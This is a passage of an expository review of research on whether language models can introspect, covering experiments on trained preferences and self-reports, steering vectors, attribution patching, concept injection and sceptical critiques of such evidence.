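where *x*ᵢ is the option's value on attribute *i*, put on a common scale. If Macbeth's weight for ceiling height is −80, a high ceiling counts heavily against a condo. The training data consisted of 50 choices for each agent and never mentioned the weights.

Each model then made 50 new choices per agent, each in its own conversation. The researchers used these choices to estimate the weights the model was actually using. The estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini. In further conversations that contained no earlier choices, the researchers showed the model two options and asked only how heavily it was weighing each attribute.

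| Correlation of reported weights with weights in use | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Models without the training on choices | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The top row compares the untrained models' reports with the trained models' weights, and shows that common sense alone would predict very little about those weights. A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means that they account for about 55%. For the bottom row, the researchers trained the models on reports for half the agents and tested them on the other half. The highest correlation the researchers know of in people is about 0.80.

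As Singh and colleagues point out, an outsider could also estimate the weights by sampling the model's choices, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them. The result still matters because of how the model must have reached its answer.

The training on reports also improved reports about preferences that nobody had instilled. For new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. This is promising, but these weights were not random, so a model could guess them. A model that chooses for Jean Valjean relies on ordinary ideas about what such a person would like, and it could use the same ideas to guess its weights. The training may only have taught the models to express those ideas better as numbers from −100 to 100.

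Plunkett and colleagues do not claim to have shown introspection. They say that training on choices could, as a side effect, have disposed the models to state the right weights. In that case the network would hold the preferences twice, in one form that drives its choices and another that drives its reports. We cannot determine from the models' answers whether the network holds one copy or two.

### Learned tendencies and a single vector

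Betley and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that models can describe their own broader tendencies. According to Plunkett and colleagues, Betley's team trained models on examples of either risk-seeking or risk-averse choices. The models then described themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, although no training example included such a description.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the mechanism in a Google model, Gemma 3 12B. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a network's behaviour without altering its original weights. An adapter in a single layer was enough. It added a vector (a list of numbers) that pointed in almost the same direction whatever text the model was reading, even a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The researchers could also train a fixed vector directly,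 without an adapter. The ten words that the cautious model's vector promoted most included "cautious" and "lowering", but also "clarinet", which has no obvious connection to caution.

The choices and the self-description do have a common cause here, though a rather crude one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the network already had a representation of risk that many of its parts used. A vector that strengthens this representation makes the model more likely to choose risky options, and would also make it more likely to answer "risk" when asked "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" This is uncomfortably close to Lindsey's example of the network that says "love" because someone has stimulated it to. One could check by asking the steered model what someone else prefers. If it again answers "risk", the vector has not given the model any knowledge specifically about itself.

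Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked that question about risk in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They trained separate vectors for risk-taking and for writing insecure code, another tendency that Betley and colleagues had studied. The two vectors had little in common, and a vector trained for one tendency seldom produced the right self-description for the other. They found no sign of a general mechanism for self-description that both tendencies shared.

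Another experiment by Wang and colleagues bears more directly on stated rules. Earlier researchers had trained models on the inputs and outputs of a numerical function, such as 3*x* + 2, under a meaningless codename. The models could then describe the function in words and in code, though they had seen only numerical examples. Wang and colleagues found that adding a vector to the network's activations wherever the codename appears is enough to produce this ability, so a single addition can let a network both apply a rule and state it. But when they trained adapters in every layer instead of one, the ability to describe the function almost vanished.

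### Behaviour first, reports later

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with random preferences on the Qwen3 models, whose weights are public. They trained the models only on choices. Models of every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new preferences with any accuracy.

In one run, the 32-billion-parameter model learned to use the intended weights before it learned to report the weights it was using. After 1,000 training steps, the weights behind its choices correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, while its reports correlated with the weights in use at only 0.25. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers had picked this run's settings from 15 random draws, partly because they produced faithful reports, so the run shows that faithful reporting can emerge from training on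 choices, but not that it usually does. In a similar sweep of Google's Gemma 4 models, some runs of the 31-billion-parameter version also produced faithful reports, but without the delay.

In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reports correlated negatively with the weights behind the models' choices. Guesses about random weights should be unrelated to them, and would seldom produce a noticeable negative correlation. These reports seem to have depended on the preferences but misdescribed them, which would make them a real example of reports that are grounded but not faithful. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this.

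The adapter had weights in all 64 of the network's layers, which process the text one after another. To find out what had changed between steps 1,000 and 3,000, Atkinson and colleagues deleted these weights layer by layer, starting from either end, and tracked how quickly the choices and reports diverged from the intended preferences. At the later checkpoint, the divergence occurred five or six layers earlier in the network, so the preferences had apparently moved to earlier layers during training. They suspect that the network already has machinery for putting information into words, and that this machinery can use a preference only if the preference is available by the time it runs.

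If so, forcing a model to store its preferences early should improve its reports. The researchers tried this on the 14-billion-parameter model, which has 40 layers and doesn't report its preferences accurately when all of them are trained. Its reports became much more faithful when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Training only late layers made the reports unrelated or negatively related to the preferences, so training fewer weights doesn't by itself explain the improvement.

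This fits well with Wang and colleagues' result with the numerical function, where an adapter in one early layer also succeeded while adapters throughout the network failed. A network trained only to behave correctly can apparently store what it learns in a place it can't draw on for its reports. That might help explain why the GPT-3 that Sherburn and colleagues trained to label strings still couldn't state the rules, although nobody has looked inside it to check.

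Atkinson and colleagues also let the 32-billion-parameter model reason in writing before it answered, and its reports were comparatively faithful even at early checkpoints. This result comes from a single run, and they don't explain it. The model may have worked through imaginary choices in writing and inferred the weights from them, which would be re-derivation from examples it made up.

### Which parts of the network do the work?

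Finding where a network stores its preferences doesn't settle whether it uses the same stored preferences to choose and to report. To compare the two tasks directly, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of very small adapters. Both adapters in each pair learned one new character's preferences from the same data. The researchers added one adapter to the step-1,000 version of the model and the other to the step-3,000 version. They kept only pairs in which both adapters chose well (a correlation of at least 0.9), the early one reported badly (below 0.3) and the late one reported well (above 0.9).

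They then used attribution patching, a method for estimating how much each part of a network contributes to an answer. It approximates the effect of switching off each part, for all the parts at once, so the network doesn't need a separate run for each one. The researchers turned the whole adapter up in seven steps between off and full strength. At each step, they calculated how sensitive the answer was to a slight change in each part's output and multiplied this by the size of that output. The part's score is the average over the steps.

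Doing this for choices gives one list of scores, *a*, and doing it for reports gives another, *b*. Their similarity is

Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / √(Σᵢ *a*ᵢ² · Σᵢ *b*ᵢ²),

which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and about 0 if the two lists are unrelated. It averaged 0.34 for the faithful adapters and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.16 to 0.36.

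Reports depended most on layer 38 in both the faithful and unfaithful models. Choices also depended most on layer 38 in the faithful models, but on layer 49 in the unfaithful ones. The preferences behind the unfaithful models' choices seem to have taken effect too late in the network for the reports to use them.

Attribution scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by intervening. They ranked an adapter's weight matrices by their importance for one task, switched on only the top few, and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task this restored. The unfaithful adapters needed 8 to 12 times as many matrices as the faithful ones to recover the same share of the effect. If the faithful models had held separate copies of each preference, one for choosing and one for reporting, the matrices that mattered for choosing should have been of little use for reporting.

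### How far this supports a common representation

Loo and colleagues inferred from GPT-4's answers that one internal state produced both its stated rule and its labels. Atkinson and colleagues examined the inside of a network, which is the most direct test of that idea so far, although they used a different task and model. Their results support the idea for the faithful models. They also show that we can't assume a shared representation, because the same network at step 1,000 chose nearly as well without one.

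All 32 faithful adapters come from one checkpoint and all 32 unfaithful ones from another, so anything else that changed in the network between steps 1,000 and 3,000 could have raised the similarity. The confidence interval doesn't account for this, because it reflects only the differences between characters. Atkinson and colleagues did run one test within a single checkpoint, using 100 characters at step 1,000. Similarity was higher where reports were more faithful, but the correlation was only 0.197, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.375.

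The measure isn't ready for judging single models either. The faithful adapters' scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, and the unfaithful ones' 0.10. If the scores in both groups are roughly bell-shaped, even a well-chosen cutoff would misclassify about one adapter in five. The researchers accept that a low score is weak evidence against a model, since the model might be a "correct confabulator" that gives true reports through a separate mechanism. But they treat high similarity as sufficient evidence of faithfulness, which seems too strong. The smaller models' backward reports suggest that a report can depend on a preference and still misstate it, and a measure of shared parts might not detect that error.

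The researchers also acknowledge that the setting is narrow. The preferences are weighted sums of five attributes, and training stored them in the adapter's weights. GPT-4 had to infer its rule from examples in the prompt, so the rule existed only in its activations. GPT-4 also had to work out how to state its rule, whereas the prompt here named the five attributes and asked for a number for each. Even a model that used only one attribute to decide would have had to report a weight for all five.

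### The sceptical case

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection. A report must depend on internal states in a way that the input alone can't account for, which is their version of privileged access. It must also come from a second-order computation, one that represents something about the model's own states. They compare this to reflection, a feature of some programming languages that lets a program obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on those descriptions, as well as use the values themselves. A language model that classifies film reviews depends on its internal states at every step, but nobody thinks it is introspecting on them.

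They then re-tested two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), the model reads short descriptions of conduct, such as telling a baby that one loves her. The experimenters compute a label for each description from the model's own activations, and the model must predict the labels of new descriptions from labelled examples. Llama models do this well. But the experimenters had built the labelling procedure to detect wrongdoing, so a model could succeed by recognising which descriptions showed bad behaviour.

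Singh and colleagues rebuilt the procedure using randomly shuffled moral judgements. The new labels still came from the model's activations but no longer followed the meaning of the text. The models' accuracy fell almost to the level they would reach by always giving the more common label. In a variant without moral judgements, the labels reflected the main way the activations varied between descriptions. A simple classifier given only the network's codes for the input words, before any layer had processed them, predicted these labels at least as well as the models did.

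Success in the original experiment therefore didn't require access to internal states. The models may still have some access, since a model could have access to some of its states and still fail on an arbitrary pattern built from shuffled labels. The criticism doesn't apply to the experiments with random preferences. Singh and colleagues call Plunkett and colleagues' study the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind and accept that its design deals well with the first condition. They think the second condition remains open, because the model could be retrieving a stored fact about its preferences instead of monitoring a decision.

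### Detecting an injected concept

They also re-tested Lindsey's concept injection. Lindsey adds a vector for some concept, such as "bread", to a model's activations and asks the model whether it detects an injected thought. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept. The model raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

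In that experiment, the trials with altered activations were also the trials in which something was unusual, so the model could have been responding to either. Singh and colleagues therefore added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5% of these trials and in 10.9% of the trials with a real one. However, the model had no way to answer that the prompt was the cause, so reporting an injection was a somewhat reasonable response to reading that it couldn't stop thinking about sushi, for example.

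Offering that third answer didn't help much. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified real injections 40% of the time and attributed them to the prompt 38% of the time. When the prompt was the actual cause, it attributed the irregularity to the prompt less often, 28% of the time. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models react to irregularity in general. They couldn't test the Claude models, which may do better. Lindsey found that those models could copy a sentence correctly while also naming a concept injected over it.

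A model can also detect an injection without identifying the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models. At the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 54% of its usable answers, but it did not name the right concept in more than 14% at any layer. Three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". When the researchers stopped injecting before the model began its answer, it detected injections about as often as before but, at the later layers, mentioned the concept much less. The right answers therefore seem to come largely from the injection making the word more likely while the model is answering. At many layers the model was just as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection, so the researchers based their conclusions on the layers where this was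 not the case.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) likewise traces detection and identification to separate circuits in different layers. But in *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into a Qwen model and found that its answers carried up to 1.05 bits of information about which one. Identifying the concept every time would take about 3.2 bits if all nine were equally likely. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the injection could have made the model more likely to name the concept even if it had recognised nothing.

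Even locating a disturbance may be easier than it sounds. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a network's activations during one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence. In an untrained network with random weights, the classifier was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Later layers carry a trace of the disturbance whether or not the network has learned anything, and a model could report the location by using that trace.

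These experiments give good evidence that some reports depend on internal states. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* identifies components that influence which position a model reports as altered. But none of the experiments involves asking a model how it makes decisions. A model that can detect when someone has altered its activations may still be unable to identify whether it is sorting blocks by colour or by size.

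### Is a shared cause enough?

Atkinson and colleagues treat a shared cause as evidence of grounding, and require only that the report also be faithful. Lederman and Mahowald require even less, counting it as introspection when a model detects an injection without knowing what was injected. Such views are respectable in philosophy. Singh and colleagues mention accounts on which we answer "Do I believe it will rain?" by thinking about the weather, without inspecting our beliefs. By analogy, a model that uses its preference about ceilings to say how much ceilings matter would be doing all that self-knowledge requires.

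Singh and colleagues don't consider this enough. They want evidence that the network represents the preference as one of its own states. Such a representation should respond to the state itself, not to a cue that usually accompanies it. It should extend to other cases of the same kind, and the network should use it for other purposes, such as hedging an answer when its processing has gone wrong. Atkinson and colleagues didn't test for any of these properties.

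Their prompts also allow a different interpretation, because they tell the model to imagine that it is Prometheus choosing a hotel. The network may have learned that Prometheus dislikes noise, and may use this fact both to choose for him and to describe his taste. One representation would then drive both the choice and the report, as the attribution scores suggest, but it would be about Prometheus rather than the model.

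That reading makes no difference to whether the stated weights produced the choices. It matters more for how far the ability might extend. A network can represent a dislike of noise as a fact and then put it into words. The same is not obviously true of the two parallel paths by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Those paths can produce 95 without the network representing anywhere that it adds this way, in which case the sum and the explanation have no representation in common.
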